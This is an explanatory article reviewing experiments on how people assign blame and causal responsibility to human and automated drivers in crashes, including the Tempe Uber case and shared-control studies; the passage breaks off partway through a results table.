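# Who is blamed when a human and an AI share control: experiments on driving and advice

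## What do blame, causation and shared control mean in these experiments?

Since the 2010s, psychologists have studied how people judge accidents that a human and a machine cause together. Participants read about a car crash, or about a person who follows a computer's mistaken advice, and then rate how much each party caused the harm and how much blame each deserves. The results describe how people judge, not who ought to pay damages or go to prison, although jurors and voters bring the same intuitions to those questions.

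Many of the experiments copy the structure of a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a city road with one operator in the driver's seat. It hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and she died at the scene. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and at each change it stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's lane. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before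 impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking and had ruled out hard braking when it could only soften a crash, not prevent it. The car therefore sounded an alert and began to slow gradually with 0.2 seconds left. The operator had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before impact, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

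In what researchers call shared control, a human and a machine can both steer or stop the same vehicle. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Awad and Levine's (2020) experiments on such crashes. The primary driver's job is to drive, and the secondary driver's job is to monitor the primary driver and override its errors. In Tempe, the software was the primary driver and the operator was the secondary driver. Uber instructed its operators to watch the road, hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Tesla's Autopilot divides the work the same way. Toyota's Guardian reverses the roles, with a person driving and a machine standing by to correct mistakes.

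Two kinds of crash recur in the experiments. In a missed intervention, both drivers err, the primary driver by making a mistake and the secondary driver by failing to correct it. Awad and Levine place the Tempe crash in this category. In a bad intervention, only the secondary driver errs, by wrongly overriding a primary driver that is on a safe course. A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 comes close to that pattern. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reported that a Tesla ran into a house at highway speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pushing the accelerator hard. An experimenter can stipulate that the software would otherwise have stayed on a safe course, but in a real crash someone has to establish that.

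Causal responsibility, blame and legal liability are separate judgements. Causal responsibility is how far an agent brought the harm about. Blame is a judgement that the agent deserves moral criticism for it. Legal liability is a finding, under a particular body of law, that a party must pay or face punishment. The Tempe crash shows how much these judgements can differ. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. But its report states that the agency does not assign fault or blame. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She later admitted the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash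 pleads guilty* (2023). Uber faced no criminal charges and quickly settled with the family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

The law draws on ordinary causal thinking. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, point out that liability requires the defendant to be a "but-for" cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's actions. Courts then also consider legal doctrine and policy, which participants in an experiment are free to ignore.

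Participants seem to separate cause from blame in some stories but not in others. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the driving experiments, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) found no reliable difference between answers to the two questions and pooled them. Carro and Lagnado found a wide difference in a story where a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the system does so. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame, and gave the user 82 for cause and 87 for blame. A finding about "responsibility" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question participants answered.

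### How a vignette experiment works

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written scenarios. The researcher writes several versions that differ in a chosen detail, assigns each participant to a version at random, and compares the average ratings. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, politics and attitude to technology, apart from random variation. A reliable difference between their ratings therefore suggests that the changed detail caused it.

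The first driving study in the 2018 paper has a typical design. In September 2017 the researchers recruited 786 US residents through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned each to one of four cars: a human primary driver with a machine secondary driver, a machine primary with a human secondary, two humans, or two machines. Participants read a description of the car and rated the competence of each driver. They then read two stories in random order, one about a bad intervention and one about a missed intervention. In both, the primary driver keeps the car in its lane. In the bad intervention, the secondary driver steers out of the lane and kills a pedestrian. In the missed intervention, the pedestrian is in the car's lane and dies when the secondary driver also keeps straight, although swerving would have killed no one. After each story, participants rated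 on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how far each caused the death.

More elaborate designs vary several details at once. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, told 2,647 people about a collision involving either a taxi driver or a self-driving car. The study also independently varied five other facts: whether the agent meant to crash, wanted to, could foresee the crash, could prevent it, and tried to prevent it. Each of the six details had two settings, which made 2⁶ = 64 versions of the story, with about 40 readers for each.

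One weakness of the method is that participants know nobody died. Awad and Levine add that people who hear about a real crash also meet upsetting details, opinion pieces and the views of community leaders, which a controlled story leaves out. Another weakness is that changing "taxi driver" to "self-driving car" also changes the reader's background assumptions. Readers may credit the car with faster reactions, or picture a wealthy company behind it. Researchers can use random assignment to tell whether the substitution made a difference, but not which assumption was responsible.

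It is also unclear what participants mean when they give a machine 60 points of blame. Awad and Levine consider several readings. Participants may think the machine itself deserves punishment, they may be using the car as a stand-in for the company that made it, or they may not be making a moral judgement, as when people blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes. Some of their participants rated the car and others rated the company. The two groups gave similar ratings, which perhaps favours the stand-in reading.

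The same opinions can also lead to different conclusions depending on how the question is asked. Independent ratings score each agent separately, so two agents can both receive 90 points, or both 10. Divided ratings make participants split a fixed total, usually 100 points, between the agents. Suppose a participant thinks that a human driver deserves 70 points of blame in each of two crashes, while the machine deserves 20 in the first and 70 in the second. Independent ratings show no change in the blame on the human. If the same participant has to divide 100 points in proportion to those opinions, the human's share falls from 78 to 50, as if the machine's error had reduced the driver's blame. Divided ratings can also hide a real change, because if the blame on both agents falls from 80 points to 40, their shares stay at 50 each.

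Independent ratings seldom add up to 100. In one missed-intervention condition of the 2018 paper, the averages were 57 for the machine and 73 for the person, a total of 130. Converted to shares, they become 44 and 56. A 2024 study by Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues also shows why blame need not behave like a fixed quantity. Participants imagined that an app had misidentified a poisonous mushroom and that a friend had eaten it. In the second of two experiments, with 501 people, the blame they put on the AI was uncorrelated with the blame they put on themselves. If they had been required to split 100 points between the two, every point added to one would have come off the other, and the correlation would have been −1 whatever they thought. A jury that apportions fault in percentages is giving divided ratings, so its figures are not directly comparable with independent ratings from an experiment.

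### Two accounts of how people arrive at blame

Bertram Malle and two colleagues proposed the path model of blame in 2014, and many later studies of machines build on it. In this model, people arrive at blame by asking a series of questions, and each answer determines what they ask next.

A person first notices a norm violation, such as a pedestrian's death, and then asks whether an agent caused it. If so, the person asks whether the agent acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the person considers the agent's reasons. For example, someone who yanks a stranger off the kerb may hurt them, but is blamed less if they wanted to save the stranger from a speeding car. If the harm was unintentional, the person asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. Stojilović and colleagues, including Malle, also list whether the agent foresaw the harm.

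Most crashes belong on the unintentional branch. In the Tempe crash, Uber's procedures make the operator's obligation clear. As for capacity, the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The software is harder to judge. Driving was its job and it had detected something in the road, but its designers had ruled out the hard braking that might have helped at the end. One reader may take that decision as evidence that the machine could not have done better, while another may think somebody should be blamed for it.

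The mushroom study fits the model on one point, since participants who thought they could have recognised the app's mistake blamed themselves more. That is a correlation, and feeling guilty might equally lead people to decide that they could have known. Stojilović and colleagues varied capacity directly and found the opposite of what the model predicts. Participants put slightly more blame on agents that were less able to prevent the crash.

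In Mark Alicke's culpable control model, published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2000, blame depends on three kinds of control, which link an agent's mind, the agent's behaviour and the outcome. Volitional behaviour control links mind to behaviour and means that the agent acted knowingly and freely, not by accident or under compulsion. Causal control links behaviour to outcome and means that the act made a real contribution to the harm. Volitional outcome control links mind to outcome and means that the agent wanted or foresaw the harm. The more control of each kind people see, the more blame they assign.

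So far this is similar to the path model, but Alicke also expects people to react to an agent with approval or distaste before they have weighed the evidence, and then to read the evidence in a way that justifies the reaction. In a 1992 experiment, he described a driver who speeds home and hits another car. The driving was the same in both versions of the story, but participants were more likely to name the driver as the main cause when he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them. By the same logic, the television show on the operator's phone in Tempe might lead people to rate the operator as more of a cause of the death than the inattention alone would warrant.

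The two models therefore differ on why people might blame a human more than a machine for the same error. On the path model, people must be answering at least one of the questions differently for the two agents, for example by thinking that the human had a stronger duty or a better chance to act. Alicke's model allows that too, but it also allows people to blame one agent more when they believe exactly the same facts about both, if that agent provokes more distaste. Comparing average blame cannot distinguish these explanations unless the study also measures or varies people's beliefs.

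### How much responsibility does the causal structure give each driver?

Before looking for a psychological explanation, it helps to know whether the causal facts already favour one driver over the other. In 2004 two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to calculate this. They start from counterfactual dependence: an outcome depends on an act if changing the act alone would have changed the outcome. They then ask how far the actual situation is from one in which the outcome depends on a given agent. If the agent's act is a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

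1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. If the act is not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, any one of the six could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five voters would have to switch sides before another voter's choice became decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. Similarly, if two children throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, one throw has to be removed before the other matters, so each child's degree is 1/2.

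A missed intervention may look like the case of the two rocks, since two agents fail together, but its structure is different. Write P = 1 if the primary driver stays on the lethal course and S = 1 if the secondary driver fails to correct it. The pedestrian dies only if both are true:

death = P × S

In the crash, P and S both equal 1. Changing either one to 0 would save the pedestrian. Either driver alone could therefore have prevented the death, so k = 0 for both and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The two degrees add up to 2 because the measure doesn't divide a fixed total between the drivers. In that respect, it resembles rating each driver's blame independently.

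In a bad intervention, the primary driver is already on a safe course, and the death depends only on whether the secondary driver steers away from it. The secondary driver again has k = 0 and a degree of 1. The primary driver's steering was not a cause, so the primary driver's degree is 0, though participants typically give the driver who made no error about 20 points out of 100. The degree of 0 depends on a modelling choice. If the primary driver could have taken back the wheel, failing to do so would be a second condition for the death, and the primary driver would also score 1. In the stories, only the secondary driver can override the other, so this does not arise.

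In both calculations, the equations and the degrees stay the same whether the human is the primary driver and the machine the secondary one, or the other way round. Causal structure therefore gives no reason to treat the human and the machine differently, so it can't explain Awad and Levine's finding that people blame the machine less than the human after a missed intervention.

One candidate, from Chockler and Halpern's own work, is what each agent knew. They define a second quantity, "degree of blame", as an agent's expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations it considers possible before acting. This is a calculated figure that leaves out intentions by design, so it is not the blame that participants rate. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility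 of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The same calculation applies to a secondary driver. Suppose the driver thinks there is a probability q that the primary driver is on a lethal course. Failing to intervene would carry a degree of responsibility of 1 if the primary driver is on such a course and 0 otherwise, so the degree of blame is q. An operator on the second lap of a familiar test route may have put q close to zero. An operator who was watching the road would have put it much higher as the car approached Herzberg. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same ambiguity in the case of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects. The degree of blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor believed, and high if judged by what the doctor should have known. People can at least use written duties and ordinary expectations of care to decide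 what a human operator should have known, but they have a much weaker basis for judging software that detected a pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle.

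## Is a machine that drives alone blamed more than a human driver?

Blame is easier to compare when a car has only one driver. Several research teams described the same crash to two groups, telling one group that a person was driving and the other that an automated system was. The driver contributes equally to the crash in both versions. In most of these experiments, participants blame the machine more, usually by a modest margin, but in some situations they blame both equally or blame the person more.

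### Easy, difficult and unfamiliar situations

People might excuse a driver who fails at something hard, but what is hard for a person may be easy for a machine. A machine should do better when a drunk pedestrian jumps into the road, because the driver must react quickly, while a person should do better when the only way past a stationary vehicle is to cross the central line illegally, because the driver must improvise. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) tested whether blame follows these differences. Its stories described simple situations, which most drivers would usually handle without a mistake; complex situations, with added complications; and novel situations, which needed a response that earlier training would not have covered.

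In the first study, 198 participants each read six stories about either a human or a machine driver, in either simple or complex situations. In every story the driver made a mistake and crashed. Participants blamed the machine more than the human, and they blamed both less when the situation was complex. The second study added novel situations and had 317 participants read five stories each. Blame per story, averaged over both kinds of driver, was 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Ratings of causal responsibility followed the same order, at 77, 63 and 50.

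Franklin and colleagues' conclusion that people blamed machines more whatever the situation is slightly too strong, because the difference was inconclusive for simple situations in the second study. The difference was also small compared with the effect of the situation's difficulty. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that difficulty explains about 28% of the variation in blame in the second study, and the type of driver about 2%.

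People may judge machines more harshly for failing because they expect them to drive better than humans. However, participants rated identical situations as more difficult when a machine was driving and thought the machine had been more likely to make a mistake, which does not fit this explanation well. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while thinking them less competent. But participants had already read five stories about crashes when they were asked how likely a mistake had been, so their answers may not show what they believed beforehand.

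### When a human should have seen it coming

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, found a situation in which people blamed a human driver more than an autonomous system. They showed 206 UK adults six illustrated traffic scenarios, each with three endings: a near miss, a collision without injury and a collision with injury. Half the participants read that the driver was an experienced person with an impeccable safety record, and half that it was an advanced autonomous system with an equally good record. Participants blamed the machine more in five of the six scenarios, but only when there was a collision. In the sixth, pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus as a car passed it, and participants blamed the human driver more.

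The researchers' explanation was that a stopped bus is a warning. An experienced driver knows that passengers who get off may cross the road, and should slow down before anyone appears. When a child runs out from between parked cars, a driver can infer much less in advance, and people may expect a machine to react faster than a person.

Another experiment, with 200 more people, tested this idea by varying the warning signs before each emergency. In one story, the strong warning was a pedestrian who stands at the kerb facing the road, looks both ways and steps out. The weak warning was a pedestrian who faces away from the road and steps backwards into it. Participants blamed the human more when the warning was strong and the machine more when it was weak. The result supports the explanation, but not very firmly, because a result at least this strong would still occur about 3% of the time if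 warnings made no difference to the gap in blame between human and machine.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the 2021 study, in which participants blamed machines more even in novel situations that ought to favour human judgement. Zhang and colleagues argue that "difficulty" is too crude a category, because poor visibility, heavy traffic and unfamiliarity may affect blame differently. A strange obstacle and a stopped bus both require judgement, but perhaps only the bus makes people think a human driver had enough notice to avoid the crash.

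Their data also suggest that dislike of the technology does not explain why people blame automated cars. Before reading the scenarios, participants rated how much they trusted automated vehicles and how likely they were to use one. Neither rating predicted how much they later blamed the machine, although a group of about 100 people is too small to rule out a weak relationship. Franklin and colleagues did find a weak relationship, but in the opposite direction, since people with more trust in automated vehicles blamed them more.

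*Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, by Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (January 2026), reports three experiments on drivers who bend or break traffic rules for a good reason. In the first, with 129 participants, the driver crossed a broken white centre line, which UK law permits when it is safe. Participants blamed the machine more than the human when an emergency, such as a pedestrian walking into the road, forced the driver to cross. Blame did not reliably differ when the situation was less urgent, such as a tow truck blocking the lane. When another 152 people read about a driver crossing solid double lines, which is illegal, they blamed the machine more in both kinds of situation, by 4.5 to 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

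The researchers thought people might have blamed the machine more because they see machines as rule-followers and find it especially wrong for them to break a rule. If so, people should be lenient towards a machine that causes harm by obeying the rule. In the third experiment, 171 people read about drivers who stayed behind the double lines, and they again blamed the machine more, even though it had obeyed the rule. An expectation that machines should follow rules therefore cannot explain both results.

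### What people assume when they lack the facts

In their taxi experiment, Stojilović and colleagues asked participants to act as investigators and measured blame twice. Participants first learned only that a self-driving car, or a taxi with a human driver and no passengers, had collided with another car at a busy junction and injured the other car's driver. They gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame and the taxi driver 59.8. After they learned the five facts that the study varied, one at a time, average blame rose to 73 and no longer differed reliably between the self-driving car and the taxi driver.

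The researchers added one of these facts, whether the driver tried to prevent the crash, to the path model of blame as "prevention effort". They reasoned that a driver who tries to avoid a crash must have seen it coming and had some means of avoiding it, so a reader who hears about the attempt can infer the other two facts. Participants blamed drivers less for crashes they had tried to prevent, and effort had a larger effect than either foreseeability or capability. In each of the 14 story versions that drew the most blame, the driver had not tried to prevent the crash.

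Most of the facts affected blame on the human and the machine almost equally, but intention affected blame on the human more. Learning that the crash was deliberate added about 12 points to the blame on the taxi driver and only about 6 to the blame on the car, perhaps because participants found it harder to believe that a car had intentions. Oddly, less able drivers received more blame, probably because the story described how good the driver was at driving in general, not whether the driver could have prevented this crash.

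The early gap may have come from assumptions people make when they lack information, for example that a self-driving car in a crash has probably malfunctioned. Or the five facts may have affected blame so strongly that they hid a difference of four points. Half the participants learned that the driver had caused the crash on purpose, which makes the story more like an assault than an accident. Some combinations of facts also made little sense. In the version that drew the most blame, at 91.5 points, a taxi driver wanted the crash and caused it deliberately, although the crash was supposedly unforeseeable.

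Missing details cannot fully explain why people blame an AI driver more than a human one. Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020), in *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, described a car hitting a jaywalking pedestrian. It was fairly clear what had happened and who was at fault, but participants still blamed the AI driver more.

### Replications and contrary results

The basic finding has held up in at least one preregistered replication, in which the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented a newly written crash to human participants, who judged the machine driver more harshly than the human driver for the same harm. The study mainly tested whether language models share this tendency. When the researchers repeated earlier experiments from the USA and China on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 blamed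 machine drivers more, but GPT-3.5 did not do so consistently. The model results add little to the evidence about people, because a model could have learned the pattern from human writing.

Other experiments have produced the opposite result. Stojilović and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people blamed automated cars less than human drivers for injuring pedestrians. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes another, with about 420 participants, in which the car hit either a pedestrian or a wall. Of those who read about a self-driving car, 56% did not hold it responsible, while 42% of those who read about a human driver did not hold the driver responsible. The form of the question may matter. Someone who thinks a car can never be responsible will not call it responsible, however badly it drove, but might still give it some points on a scale from 0 to 100 for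 causing the death.

In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham found no general difference in blame between humans and machines across three studies with 628 participants in total. People blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, human or machine. In those scenarios, however, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to the harm, so participants could compare them directly. Someone who reads about only one driver has to make the comparison from memory or imagination.

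It is also difficult to describe the same accident for both kinds of driver. Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise an experiment by Liu and Du (2021) on a partly automated car, in which participants blamed the automated system more than the human. In the story participants read, the system erred because it malfunctioned, while the human erred through inattention. Participants were therefore judging two different failures, and the result can't show how they would have judged the system and the human for the same one.

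There is fairly good evidence that people who read about a collision tend to blame a machine driver somewhat more than a human one. But foreseeable danger, near misses and extra information about the driver can all remove or reverse the difference, so the evidence does not support a general rule that people judge machines more harshly. There are also fewer independent studies than there appear to be. Stojilović and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Zhang's group in support of their result, but that paper's data are a subset of the six-scenario experiment published in 2023. Most participants were internet users recruited through paid survey platforms. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that automated vehicles were not in widespread use, so most participants were presumably judging them by reputation. People who ride in them regularly may judge differently.

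### The effect of calling a machine autonomous

The wording of a vignette can change how much people blame a machine for the same accident. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, wrote 24 short accounts of accidents in factories, hospitals and other settings. In one, a sharp metal rod on the production line impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that "a fabrication machine" was.

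Among 145 participants, calling the device a "robot" raised the blame they placed on it by 0.29 points on a scale from 1 to 7. It also raised their ratings of the device's agency by 0.27 points. Agency means mental abilities such as planning and self-control, which the researchers distinguish from the capacity to feel. A second study with 143 participants gave almost the same results, and the label did not change how much people thought the device could feel. In both studies, higher agency ratings statistically accounted for about half of the label's effect on blame.

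That analysis cannot show that perceived agency caused the blame, so a third study varied the robot's abilities. The 282 participants read about an armed military robot that fired during a raid and killed a girl. For some, the robot had advanced sensors and needed little human oversight, while for others it was a more basic model. Participants attributed more agency to the advanced robot and blamed it more, 3.5 points compared with 3.0. This is better evidence, but people may have blamed the advanced robot more because they expected its better sensors to help it recognise a child, and not because it seemed more like an agent.

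The experiments compare machines with other machines, so they do not show why people would blame a machine more than a person. If perceived agency alone determined blame, people should blame the machine less, because they generally see less agency in robots than in humans. The results do suggest caution about the driving studies, because a phrase such as "advanced autonomous computer system" may itself add a little to the machine's blame.

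### Who else receives the blame

Besides blaming the car, people seem to blame other parties more when a self-driving taxi crashes than when a human-driven one does. Stojilović and colleagues asked participants to rate each party's blame independently. The company behind the self-driving car received 68 points, compared with 35 for the company that employed the human taxi driver. The car's programmer received 71 points and its manufacturer 66, while the taxi driver's instructor received 21. Participants also blamed the injured driver of the other car slightly more when the taxi was self-driving (26 points, compared with 21).

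Dawtry and Callan did not find this wider spread. Participants blamed a safety manager equally whether the accident involved a "robot" or a "machine", and the military robot's sophistication did not reliably change how much they blamed its operator or the commanding officer. In every case they blamed these people much more than the device. This may be because the stories named people with a direct duty to keep the device safe, and that duty was the same in each version.

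In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared blame for people who drove a car themselves with blame for people who used an automated one. They made the same comparison between soldiers who acted themselves and soldiers who handed their duties to a robot. Participants put less blame on the person, and more on the manufacturer and the technology company's executives, when the person was less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm.

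McManus and colleagues found this pattern both when participants divided blame among the parties and when they rated each party separately, so people seem to blame companies more, not just give them a larger share of a fixed total. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) cites earlier experiments with similar results, in which people shifted responsibility from a person to the vehicle or its manufacturer when a fully automated car had no controls for that person to override it.

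## Who is blamed when a human and a machine share the driving?

People who read about a crash tend to blame a machine that drove alone slightly more than a human who did, but this can reverse when a human and a machine share control. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies of shared control, run between 2016 and 2019. When only one driver erred, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the machine less than the human. The gap was about 17 points out of 100 in two of the studies, but only 2.6 points in the largest, which was also the only one with a nationally representative sample.

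### The cars and the crashes

The studies covered six kinds of car, two of which were shared-control cars. The primary driver was a human in one, as in Toyota's Guardian, and a machine in the other, as in Tesla's Autopilot. The comparison cars were an ordinary car with one human driver, a fully automated car, a car with two human drivers, and a car with two driving programs. Study 1 compared the shared-control cars with the two-human and two-program cars, and Study 2 compared them with the cars that had a sole driver.

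In the missed-intervention story, Hank is driving along a mountain road when he rounds a bend and sees a pedestrian walking in his lane. He brakes, but the brakes fail. He could save the pedestrian by moving into the other lane, which is empty, but he decides not to. The car's software could override him but doesn't. In the version with a machine primary driver, the car senses the pedestrian and stays in its lane, and Hank, the only passenger, decides not to override it. In the bad intervention, the pedestrian is walking in the other lane, and the secondary driver steers the car into him.

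The word "decides" makes these crashes different from the one in Tempe, where the operator was looking at a phone. A reader could see Hank's decision as close to a deliberate killing. That might widen the gap in blame between human and machine, since Stojilović and colleagues found that intention raised blame about twice as much for a taxi driver as for a self-driving car. But it can't be the whole explanation, because steering into a pedestrian is also a decision, and participants blamed humans and machines almost equally for that.

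The failed brakes also seem to have affected the ratings. In Studies 1 and 2, they appear only in the missed-intervention story. In Study 2, when Hank was driving an ordinary car, participants gave the car or its manufacturer 18 points after he swerved into the pedestrian, but 36 points after the brakes failed and he stayed in his lane. This complicates comparisons between the two kinds of crash, but it doesn't explain why blame differed between cars, since every kind of car had the same brake failure.

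Participants rated the human and the machine independently. For the machine, participants in Study 1 rated the car, while those in Study 2 rated either the car or the company that made it. Study 3 added a third group who rated the programmer, but the researchers later dropped those data. For the main analysis, they combined the car and company ratings. In Studies 1 to 3, they also combined ratings of blame and causal responsibility and called the result "blame", so any difference in those studies may partly reflect differences in perceived causation. Studies 4 and 5 asked only about blame.

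### When only one driver errs

When one driver wrongly overrode the other, participants blamed the driver who intervened far more than the primary driver. In Study 1, a human who wrongly overrode the machine received 87 points of blame, and a machine that wrongly overrode the human received 84. The primary drivers, who had done nothing wrong, received 16 and 19, respectively. Results were similar in Study 2, where the human who intervened received 83 points and the machine 78.

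Awad and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much each feature of a driver added to the rating. Making an error added 64 points in Study 1 and 58 in Study 2. Being human added only 2.1 and 3.4 points in those studies, and it subtracted 1.5 points in Study 3. The effects of being human in Studies 1 and 2 were each statistically significant at the 5% level alone, but not after a correction for the number of tests, so the researchers reported no reliable difference between humans and machines.

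This does not show that people treat humans and machines alike. In both studies, the human who erred received 3 to 5 points more blame than the machine that erred, and ratings of around 80 or higher left limited room for a larger gap.

### When both drivers err

The 2018 version of the paper lists the average for every driver in every car. These are the Study 1 ratings after a missed intervention:

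| Car | Primary driver | Secondary driver | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 73.5 | 74.0 | 147.5 |
| Human primary, machine secondary | 77.7 | 53.4 | 131.1 |
| Machine primary, human secondary | 57.2 | 72.7 | 129.9 |
| Two machines | 67.5 | 68.5 | 136.0 |

Each machine in the all-machine car received about 68 points of blame. With a human partner, a machine received 11 points less as the primary driver and 15 less as the secondary driver, although it behaved the same way. A human's blame hardly depended on the partner. With a machine partner instead of a human one, a human received 4 points more as the primary driver and 1 point less as the secondary driver, both within the margin of error.

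Awad and colleagues describe the result as a shift of blame away from the machine and towards the human. Their data support only the decrease in blame for the machine. The human received about as much blame as when paired with another human. If participants had been dividing 100 points of blame, the human primary driver's share would have risen from 50 to 59 when a machine replaced the human monitor, mostly because the machine was rated lower.

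*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes an excessive share of responsibility. In Study 1, the operator of a shared-control car received more blame than the machine for an equal failure, but no more than a human in the same role with a human partner. The operator's share was therefore not excessive by that comparison, though the leniency towards the machine may have been.

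Participants blamed the machine less without blaming anyone else in the story more, so the combined blame was also lower for mixed pairs than for two humans. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an experiment in the US, Japan and Germany, found no such shortfall in a military setting, where participants held a human–robot team about as responsible as a team of two humans. However, they rated the team as a whole, which is not the same as adding up separate ratings of its two members.

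In Study 2, sharing control reduced blame for the machine much more than for the human. A machine that drove alone received 75.6 points of blame, almost the same as the 75.7 for a human who drove alone. The machine received 59.5 as the primary driver with a human monitor and 48.5 as the monitor of a human driver, which was 27 points less than when it drove alone. The human received 72.8 as the primary driver and 70.2 as the monitor, which was less than 6 points below the rating for driving alone.

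Comparing the two crashes shows the same asymmetry. A secondary driver should receive less blame for a missed intervention than for a bad one, because failing to steer is an omission and because the primary driver has also erred. In Study 1, the difference was 10 points for a human monitoring a human, 13 for a machine monitoring a machine, 14 for a human monitoring a machine and 30 for a machine monitoring a human. Study 2 repeated the last two comparisons and found differences of 13 and 30. The human driver's error seems to reduce the machine's blame much more than the machine's error reduces the human's.

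Participants rated Hank and the car as about equally competent, whether Awad and colleagues asked before the crash story (Study 1) or after it (Study 2). The researchers left the cause of the gap in blame open. Both versions of the paper discuss an idea from legal philosophy, that people find a voluntary act a better explanation of harm than a physical process. In 2018 the researchers wrote that, given this idea, it was surprising that machines received so much blame. In the published version they wrote that the idea agreed with machines receiving less. Because the idea fits either emphasis, it does not yet explain much about the gap.

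### Separating the driver's role from being human

In a shared-control car, the human and the machine always have different roles, so a direct comparison of the two mixes the effect of being human with the effect of being the primary driver. A regression can separate them because the roles are reversed in half the cars. For the 382 people in Study 2 who read about shared-control cars, the equation for a missed intervention was

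blame = 57.4 + 17.5 × human − 6.8 × secondary

Here "human" is 1 for a human and 0 for a machine, and "secondary" is 1 for the secondary driver and 0 for the primary driver. The constant, 57.4, is therefore the predicted blame for a machine that is the primary driver. The other predictions follow by adding the terms that apply:

| Driver | Calculation | Predicted blame | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
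| Machine, primary | 57.4 | 57.4 | 59.5 |
| Machine, secondary | 57.4 − 6.8 | 50.6 | 48.5 |
| Human, primary | 57.4 + 17.5 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| Human, secondary | 57.4 + 17.5 − 6.8 | 68.1 | 70.2 |

(The predictions come from the unrounded coefficients, which is why one of them differs by 0.1 from the sum shown.)

When the human is driving and the machine is monitoring, both effects increase the human's blame relative to the machine's, for a gap of 17.5 + 6.8 = 24.3 points. When the machine is driving, the effects partly cancel, and the gap is 17.5 − 6.8 = 10.7 points. The 17.5 is the average of these two gaps. Testing only Guardian-style cars would have produced a gap more than twice as large as testing only Autopilot-style cars.

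Each prediction misses the actual figure by about 2 points. The equation has the secondary role reducing blame equally for humans and machines, but it actually reduced the machine's blame by 11.0 points and the human's by 2.5. One reading is that people are especially forgiving of a machine that only monitors. Another is that participants gave out more blame in total when the machine was the primary driver (130 points compared with 121). Because each car had one human and one machine, both readings describe the same numbers, and the data can't show which is better. The pattern did not appear in Study 1, where the two cars received almost the same total blame, so it may be due to chance.

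The effect of role was inconsistent across studies. Being the secondary driver changed blame by −1.8 points in Study 1, −6.8 in Study 2, +1.7 in Study 3, −0.1 in Study 4 and +1.4 in Study 5. The 6.8-point difference in Study 2 therefore illustrates the method but is not a good estimate of how people treat monitors in general. It remains unsettled whether people blame the agent who drove more or less than the agent who had the last chance to act. The effect of being human, by contrast, had the same sign in every study.

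### How large is the gap?

The effect kept the same sign but varied in size. The averages below come from the regressions for missed interventions and lie midway between the primary and secondary roles.

| Study | Date | Participants in the analysis | What participants read | Machine | Human | Gap |
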